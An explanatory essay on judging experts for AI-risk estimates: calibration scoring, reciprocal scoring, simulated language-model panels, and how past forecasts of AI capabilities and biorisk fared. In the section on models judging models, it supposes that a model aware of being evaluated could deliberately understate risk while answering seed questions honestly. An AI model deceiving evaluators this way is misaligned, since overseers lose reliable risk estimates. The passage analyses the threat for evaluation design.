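| Interval | Act without further argument when every value in it supports the same choice | What to do when the values support different choices |
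| Reasons without a number | Explain a decision to the people who bear its costs | How much cost the risk justifies |

At $50 million, the break-even probability is 0.5%, which is inside the interval, so the official needs another rule. A cautious official might use only the top of the range and buy the safeguard. Another might take a weighted average of the two ends. Giving 1.4% of the weight to the 30% estimate and the rest to the 0.1% estimate is enough to justify the purchase (0.014 × 30% + 0.986 × 0.1% = 0.52%). But this turns the interval back into a single probability, and citizens can fairly ask how the official chose the weight.

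## How to tell who is an expert, and who can stand in when few exist

An official who gives one expert's estimate of 30% a weight of 1.4%, and another's estimate of 0.1% the rest, has decided which expert to believe. Every method that uses judgement requires a similar choice. Panel organisers decide whom to invite, base-rate forecasters decide which past cases count as similar, and someone must judge whether a probability is above the break-even value. Some researchers think tests can show whose judgement is good. Critics reply that a person can pass every available test and still be badly wrong about an event nobody has seen.

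### When experience produces skill

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, while Daniel Kahneman studied professionals whose confident judgements were wrong. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. The paper concludes that people develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings contain dependable cues and they get enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. For example, some nurses in neonatal units can tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests show it, because they have seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones had an infection.

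Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any dependable public cue would already have changed the price. Long-range political forecasters seem to fail it too. When Philip Tetlock tested experts on such forecasts, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often predicted correctly which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

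Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A virologist who has trained dozens of students has learned where novices go wrong in the laboratory, but nobody has had similar practice judging what novices could do with an AI system that doesn't exist yet. An organiser therefore has more reason to trust the virologist on which steps novices get wrong than on how much the next model will help them.

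Confidence doesn't reveal who has the skill, because it depends more on whether someone's information is consistent than on whether it is reliable. Several news articles based on the same flimsy claim can make a reader very sure of it. These conditions apply to intuition, but a person can also reach a good answer by calculation, as astronomers do for asteroids. Calculating AI risks is difficult because most of the numbers involved are themselves judgements.

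### Reputation is a weak guide

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts can tell who among them will perform well. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants rated themselves and one another, from 0 to 10, on how well they would answer factual questions about their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again.

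The participants agreed closely about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves had a 0.85 correlation with their colleagues' ratings of them, although some had met only through introductions of about a minute. But reputation had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the twelve rounds across the workshops.

That result doesn't show that reputation is worthless, because each workshop had at most 25 people and could easily have missed a modest effect. In five of the six workshops, the better-regarded experts were at least slightly more accurate after the discussion. The six correlations between reputation and accuracy average about 0.2 in their favour, which would account for only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The group's average answer after discussion was generally at least as accurate as that of its most respected member.

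*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar pattern among 76 participants in a study of natural resource management. Their title, age and employer made no clear difference to accuracy or calibration. People who had written at least one technical report or scientific publication were somewhat better calibrated than those who had not. Organisers can use credentials to exclude people who know nothing about a subject, but they need something else to rank the rest.

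### Testing experts with seed questions

The best-developed alternative is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. The organisers ask each expert seed questions from the expert's own field. They already know the answers to these questions or will soon learn them. The expert answers each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The organisers score these answers and use the scores to weight the expert's answers to the questions they care about.

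The calibration score measures whether the true answers fall where they should. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5% of them will fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. With N seed questions, the analyst calculates:

2 × N × the sum, over the four intervals, of s × ln(s/p)

Here p is the share of true answers that should fall in an interval and s is the share that did. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. (The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.)

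An expert could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the intervals, where p is the probability assigned to an interval and r is the share of the whole scale it covers. The analyst averages this score over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight.

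Suppose three experts answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For each expert, half of the true answers fall above the median and half fall below it. The cutoff here is 0.05, though analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the best-scoring combination.

| Expert | Typical percentiles | True answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
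| Cautious | 20, 50, 80 | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 70% |
| Bolder | 35, 50, 65 | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 30% |
| Very sure | 45, 50, 55 | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

The very sure expert gives ranges a sixth as wide as the cautious expert's and gets an information score about eight times as high. But the very sure expert's calibration score is hundreds of times lower, so an expert can't gain weight just by sounding precise.

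### How well the weights work

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared weighting experts by their performance on test questions with weighting them equally, using 33 studies commissioned by organisations such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Performance weights scored better in 32 studies, but they were scored on the same questions used to set them. Robert Clemen had already objected that this proves little. He had tested performance weights on questions not used to set them, and they scored better than equal weights in only 9 of 14 older studies.

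Colson and Cooke answered the objection by setting the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the other 20%, for every possible split. The weighted panel did better than the unweighted panel in 26 of the 33 studies. A result that good would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the weights made no difference. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted panel did better in 42. Cooke co-wrote both papers and so was testing his own method, but the data are public.

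The weighted panels performed better overall because they gave narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for the equally weighted panels. For an official who is mainly worried about an unexpected bad outcome, equal weights may be the safer choice.

Much of the benefit of performance weighting can be had without the weights, by combining experts' whole probability distributions instead of averaging their medians. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200 with or without weights. Across 570 predictions, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times as large as the error from combining distributions equally,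 and 1.65 times as large as the error from combining them with performance weights. An organiser who has no seed questions can therefore get most of the improvement by asking experts for ranges and combining the resulting distributions equally.

The strongest evidence for testing experts comes from their individual scores. About three quarters of the 530 experts in these studies failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level, although all of them had passed some check of their credentials. To test whether luck explained the differences between experts, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have produced that result in two or three.

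A single expert's weight is much less reliable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. The method is also fairly demanding, according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, and Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding analysts who can run it.

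### Seed questions about present AI systems

Researchers could easily write seed questions about today's AI. For example, before the results of an uplift trial come out, an organiser could ask panellists how many novices finished each step with and without a model. A panel on cyberattacks could estimate how often a new model solved a set of tasks, using results that an evaluator has scored but not yet published.

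Good answers to seed questions, whose answers can be checked, would show that an expert knows the field and doesn't give ranges that are too narrow. People who are overconfident on some questions tend to be overconfident on others, so the results probably also help predict whether the same person's ranges for future models will be too narrow. But an expert can know exactly what present systems do and have no idea what a much stronger one would do. Even in established fields, researchers have rarely checked whether seed scores predict accuracy on the real questions, because the answers to those usually never become known. The cross-validation studies tested whether scores on some seed questions predicted scores on others.

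An organiser can partly close this gap by choosing seed questions that also require experts to predict capabilities they have not seen. The organiser could show experts results only for models released before a certain date and ask them to predict the next generation's results. Someone who does this well several times has shown some skill at judging unseen capabilities, though only one generation ahead. Burgman and colleagues similarly recommend test questions that resemble the ones the experts will have to answer.

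Ten or twenty seed questions can't test how well an expert judges very small probabilities. A perfectly calibrated expert expects only one answer in ten to fall outside their 90% range, so the test can't distinguish someone who is good at judging one-in-a-thousand risks from someone who is hopeless at it.

### Tests that need no right answers

An organiser can check whether an expert's answers are consistent without knowing which are true. The sceptic whose views on a cyberattack implied a risk of extinction ten times higher than the one they stated would fail this check. So would anyone who thought a disaster more likely by 2030 than by 2040.

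Organisers can also check an expert's consistency by asking the same question twice, some weeks apart, because inconsistency can make an expert noticeably less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's own judgements and then used it on new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time.

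Jackson and colleagues suggest similar checks for whole risk models. If a large change in one input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. If different panels' answers lead to the same ranking of the most important inputs, the model's structure is at least stable. They acknowledge that a model could pass both checks and still misrepresent the world. Consistency tests can expose careless experts, but when a careful optimist and a careful pessimist disagree, the tests can't show who is right.

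### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, so organisers can pay them before anyone knows the outcome. The 2022 tournament on extinction risks used it for questions that can't be settled for decades.

Reciprocal scoring assumes that effort brings people closer to the truth. If you expect the other forecasters to work hard and end up near the right answer, your best prediction of their forecasts is your own best estimate of that answer. The method also assumes that you have no easier way to guess their forecasts. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

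*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that both assumptions are doubtful for extinction by AI. Forecasters can't get closer to the truth by working harder if there is little evidence to find. They can also now easily guess one another's answers, because the tournament published its results. The median superforecaster put the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%. Someone who believes the risk is 5%, but expects most of the others to stay near 0.38%, will earn more by answering 0.38%. Forecasts in a later tournament might then agree more closely even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

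Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore private information. A specialist who has seen alarming test results that the others haven't will predict the others' forecasts best by leaving those results out. Organisers can reduce these problems by asking new questions, giving everyone the same evidence, and asking separately for each person's own belief. They can't score that belief, but they can see how far it is from the person's scored answer.

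### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that even a long record of ordinary forecasts is almost no evidence of someone's skill with rare events. They consider a forecaster who is perfect except that he never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score to be 95% sure of ranking a fully perfect forecaster above him.

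They assume the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only 1% of the questions involve an event rare enough for the two forecasters to differ. On those questions, the 1% floor worsens the expected log score by about 0.0025. The average difference over all the questions is about 0.000025. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting a difference of about 0.01² takes on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million, forecasts.

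Because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of the random variation comes from one of them getting easier questions or luckier outcomes. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1%, so luck on those questions wouldn't affect the comparison. By a rough calculation, the perfect forecaster would then come out ahead about 95% of the time after a little over a thousand questions about rare events, of which about six would happen. If the true probabilities were still spread evenly between 0 and 1, the organisers would need over 100,000 questions to include that many about rare events. But they can choose questions about rare events, such as whether a given bank will fail this year or whether a particular region will have a major earthquake.

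A thousand questions is a lot, but an organiser could collect them over a few years and correct for any exaggeration in the forecasts. This answers the statistical part of the argument, but it doesn't show that skill at forecasting bank failures and earthquakes carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land. Real forecasters also make many other errors, which would make a 1% floor harder to detect than in the example.

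Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high estimates. They argue that because the log score penalises underestimates of rare events so heavily, an unsure forecaster should report the high end of the plausible range. In a footnote, they say more accurately that the best answer is the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 2.8%, although half of the possibilities are 0.1% or lower. An official who wants to minimise expected losses should use 2.8%, even though it looks inflated.

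Estimates of AI risk may be biased by who gives them. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Employees of AI companies may have the opposite bias, since high estimates could lead to rules that cost their employers money. Whoever collects the estimates can at least publish them separately for each group.

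### Ten experts who make the same mistakes

Having more experts helps less if they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of their answers is as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each expert's error has a variance of 1, the average of n independent errors has a variance of 1/n. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1) × r. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts.

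| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 experts | Value of 100 experts | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, adding 90 more people of the same kind to a panel of ten contributes almost nothing, while inviting a different kind of person contributes much more. Two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each group and none between them, are worth 3.3 independent experts, compared with 1.8 for ten people of the same kind. An organiser with ten places should therefore fill them from several professions, even if one profession has better credentials.

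The 0.5 is only an illustration. Researchers can measure correlations between experts' errors only on questions with known answers. Cooke and colleagues mention an analysis of older panels that found few experts whose errors were strongly correlated, but those panels mostly judged technical quantities in established fields. People who estimate AI risk often read the same few reports, and may all be wrong about the same thing, such as how fast AI will improve.

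### When hardly anyone knows both subjects

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed whom to ask for risk estimates. The participants thought that experts in the field where the harm would occur give the most valid estimates but are scarce. They considered knowledge of both that field and AI necessary for a meaningful answer, and people with both are rarer still. The shortage may ease as more specialists use AI in their own work.

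While few people have all the relevant expertise, an organiser can split a question so that each person answers only the part they know. AI evaluators could estimate how often a future model would give a novice correct instructions for a laboratory procedure, and virologists could estimate how often a novice with correct instructions would succeed. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that neither group could have made alone. The groups would have to agree on what counts as "correct", and the product would miss the effects of interaction between the model and the novice, such as the model helping the novice fix a mistake.

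Jackson and colleagues also argue that researchers ask experts for so many numbers partly because existing AI tests measure the wrong things. Better tests would reduce the need for experts. For example, a trial in which novices attempt the procedure with a model's help would measure how much present models help, so the panel would only have to judge how much more a future model would help.

### Superforecasters as substitutes

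Superforecasters meet one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than most specialists. They have made hundreds of forecasts and learned the results, so they have had practice at turning evidence into probabilities. A biosecurity expert may never have had a probability estimate scored. In the uplift trial, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust everyone's estimates of extinction risk, would still trust forecasters' estimates over AI experts'.

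Forecasters practise mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years and that anyone can research from public sources. Participants at the workshop doubted that forecasters' skill would carry over to very technical questions, such as whether a particular AI ability would help with a particular step of a cyberattack. The answer might depend on something that only people who do the work know. Organisers can ask specialists to write down what they know and forecasters to turn it into probabilities. But if the specialists all overlook the same thing, the forecasters probably will too.

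### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with language models. They gave one model five roles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. In each role, the model read the evidence and wrote an estimate, a range and its reasons. Another model summarised the answers without attributing them, and the first model then revised its estimate in each role.

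Nobody knows the right answers to most risk questions, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took three sets of hacking tasks on which other researchers had measured the success rates of AI systems. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest, in a single round without feedback. The correlation between estimates and true results was between 0.91 and 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems.

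Those correlations overstate how well the panels would judge unseen capabilities. One set of tasks included finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, and these types of task differ greatly in difficulty. Guessing the average for each type gave a correlation of 0.79, and within a single type the panels' correlation was only about 0.71. On the other two sets, the correlation was negative when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the tasks. Restoring the systems' names produced most of the improvement, so the panels relied heavily on what they already knew about those systems. Nobody has such knowledge of a model that doesn't exist. On one set, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, the case that matters most here.

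The panels were also overconfident, since their ranges contained the true result only 39% to 80% of the time. Most human experts are overconfident too under Cooke's test.

Lorenz and Fritz next repeated three studies of human experts, using simulated panels. In one, Malcolm Murray and colleagues had asked two groups of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with an AI's help. The two groups differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of them by 5 points, and the Claude panel by 12.8. In the other two studies, on ransomware and rising sea levels, the simulated panels agreed with people on most quantities but differed more on open-ended counts and distant dates. Both panels' median estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under strong warming were about half the human figure of 120 millimetres.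 For 2300, the two panels' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

One advantage of simulated experts is that they are much easier to question again than a human panel. In the ransomware study, both panels' estimates of the average ransom were much too low. The written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had started from the average over all victims, including those who refuse to pay, instead of the average among those who pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, ran it again and got answers much closer to the human ones. But if researchers look for mistakes only when the answers differ from what they expected, some of the resulting agreement will come from that selective checking.

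A simulated panel of five is worth far fewer than five experts. In the ransomware study, when the same model played different roles, its answers differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. When different models played the same role, their answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. If the errors of five roles correlate at 0.95, they are worth 1.04 independent experts by the formula above. Lorenz and Fritz therefore treat disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement within a panel. Even models from different developers have learned from much of the same text, so they may share errors that comparing them would not reveal.

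### Models judging the risk of models

Jackson and colleagues also object that simulated experts are built in the same way as the systems whose danger they are estimating. Part of the worry is that a model learns mostly from text written before its release, so it may underestimate what later models can do, and a group of similar models may all make that mistake. Human experts can also be out of date, but their knowledge doesn't all end at about the same time.

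As models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, a model that favours its own release, or that of similar models, could also give deliberately low estimates of risk. Seed questions wouldn't reliably catch this, because the model could answer them honestly and lower only the estimates that affect a decision. A human expert with shares in an AI company could do the same, but organisers can ask about shares. They know much less about how to detect a model's aims.

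The people who run the panel may be a more immediate problem. A company that can rerun an elicitation in an afternoon can keep changing the roles and wording until the risk looks acceptable. An evaluator could prevent that by requiring the company to register the questions, models and number of runs in advance. Policymakers may still distrust the results because human experts have a standing that software lacks, even where the software is more accurate.

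Excluding simulated experts altogether would also have a drawback, because large risk models need hundreds of estimates and there aren't enough human experts to supply them. An evaluator could use AI models from several developers to estimate the many minor quantities, and reserve the human experts for the few that could move the result across the break-even probability.

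## How past estimates of AI capabilities and their risks turned out

Seed questions mostly test people on AI systems that already exist. Past forecasts of AI are a more direct check on how well people judge unseen capabilities, and a few dozen have reached their target dates since 2025. Most of these come from studies by one organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute.

### The 2022 tournament

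The extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A later post by the institute reverses the two numbers.) The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general. The experts weren't typical of their fields. About 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

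Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of debate, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. They promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030 and bonuses for persuasive reasons, and they used reciprocal scoring for the longest-range questions.

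According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests the estimates partly reflect a general outlook, not just knowledge of each subject.

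### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
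| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 using the experts'. But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so the table may show little more than one mistake about the speed of AI progress.

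Other forecasters made the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes another contest, which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH so much that the true results fell in the far upper tail of their predictions. The two contests shared a test and overlapped in time, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

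By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured about 0.01 million.

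Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' practice both seem to have improved their accuracy, but neither clearly helped more than the other.

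Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend. Anyone who convenes a panel on AI capabilities should therefore at least publish the trend's forecast beside the panel's.

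The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views on extinction to trust. They found correlations close to zero between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, none of them significant. But 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly, so the tournament could have missed a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between skill and a low estimate of risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects skill. The expected correlation would then be 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is barely detectable in a sample of 169 people. For now, neither optimists nor pessimists can use the tournament to argue that the better forecasters share their view.

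### A capability that arrived five years early

The biorisk survey by Williams and colleagues recorded expectations about a capability much closer to a specific harm. Of its 46 experts, 27 said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts estimated the risk of an epidemic in thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. Most expected these results to come between 2030 and 2040, but AI achieved one of them, matching the top virologists, by April 2025. It had probably also achieved a second, a strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

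Most participants therefore forecast the test result at least five years too late. Nobody can check their forecasts of the epidemic itself until the end of 2028, and even then, a year without an epidemic will be nearly as likely if the risk was 1.5% as if it was 0.3%.

Experts do not seem to have adopted the higher estimate once its condition came true. The median expert had said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After that happened, the institute surveyed a different panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimate.

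The panels differed, and some members of the later one may not have known about the result. They may also have expected safeguards to work. The first panel thought that safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders could cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Another possible explanation is that people expect a test result to be a sign of much broader ability, then consider it less important when a model achieves it without obvious consequences. An evaluator using a panel's conditional estimate should ask the panel again when the condition is met instead of assuming that it still believes the estimate.

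### The novice laboratory trial

The later survey also asked respondents to forecast the results of an experiment then under way. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do practical laboratory work. The 153 people recruited, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

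A computer randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Staff gave no instructions beyond the goals and safety training, and the judges didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The test for whether AI helped gave a p-value of 0.759, meaning that a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time if AI made no difference. The median forecaster had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it. When calculating how many people to recruit, the researchers had assumed that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it.

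| | Success without AI | Success with AI | With AI ÷ without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain why fewer people succeeded with AI than forecast. If the true rate had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%. The 12% forecast for people without AI is still plausible, since at that rate five or fewer successes would happen about 9% of the time.

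The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, followed by the median biosecurity expert, and the virologists, who know the work best, were the least accurate. But the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant differences between the groups. The p-values for virologists compared with everyone else were 0.065 for success with AI and 0.179 for success without it. The p-values for superforecasters compared with all the experts were 0.239 and 0.727. When the institute repeatedly drew random samples from the forecasts, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

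Another comparison looks worse for the virologists, because none of them was among the top 15 scorers on the trial's 12 questions. Those 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If all 77 forecasters had been equally skilled, the chance of no virologist making the top 15 would have been about 1.5%. But the institute calls the cutoff of 15 arbitrary, and a forecaster who overestimates novices in general will lose points on many of the questions.

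The ranking also changes if we compare forecasts of uplift, which the trial was meant to measure. The virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.33, which is less than the superforecasters' 2.00 and closer to the result. Dividing one median by another only roughly indicates what a typical member of a group believed. The virologists' main mistake may have been overestimating beginners, with or without AI, perhaps because they forgot how hard laboratory work is without a teacher.

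### What the trial can't rule out

Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to show much about the size of the uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.25. Given the success rate without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

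Hong and colleagues found signs of a modest benefit elsewhere in the data. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The team also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

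The participants' experience suggests why good test scores didn't lead to success. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA, errors that an expert might have noticed but a novice often couldn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Heavier use of AI didn't predict success at growing cells, although participants had only four hours of training in using it and 40% never showed a model a picture of their work.

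These results apply to models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since later models make fewer such errors and people are learning to use models better. The trial also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with newer models. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. In a separate computer-based study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without it. That is a much larger effect than anyone has measured in hands-on laboratory work.

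### Eighteen months of forecasts

The most recent scoring of AI forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compared predictions from early 2025 onwards, including some of Todd's own, with events up to October 2026. Todd joined the institute's standing panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, which was also well above the average. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

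The largest forecasting error concerned open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

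Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether this would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 8% two years later, while doubling every year gives 16%. Doubling is usually the closer forecast when scores are very low, though a score can't double for long before it approaches 100%. Both reasons complicate the advice to follow the trend, because forecasters have to choose which trend to extend and whether to extend it linearly or exponentially.

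According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. *AI 2027* also did well, since progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. But it underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It predicted that the largest would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

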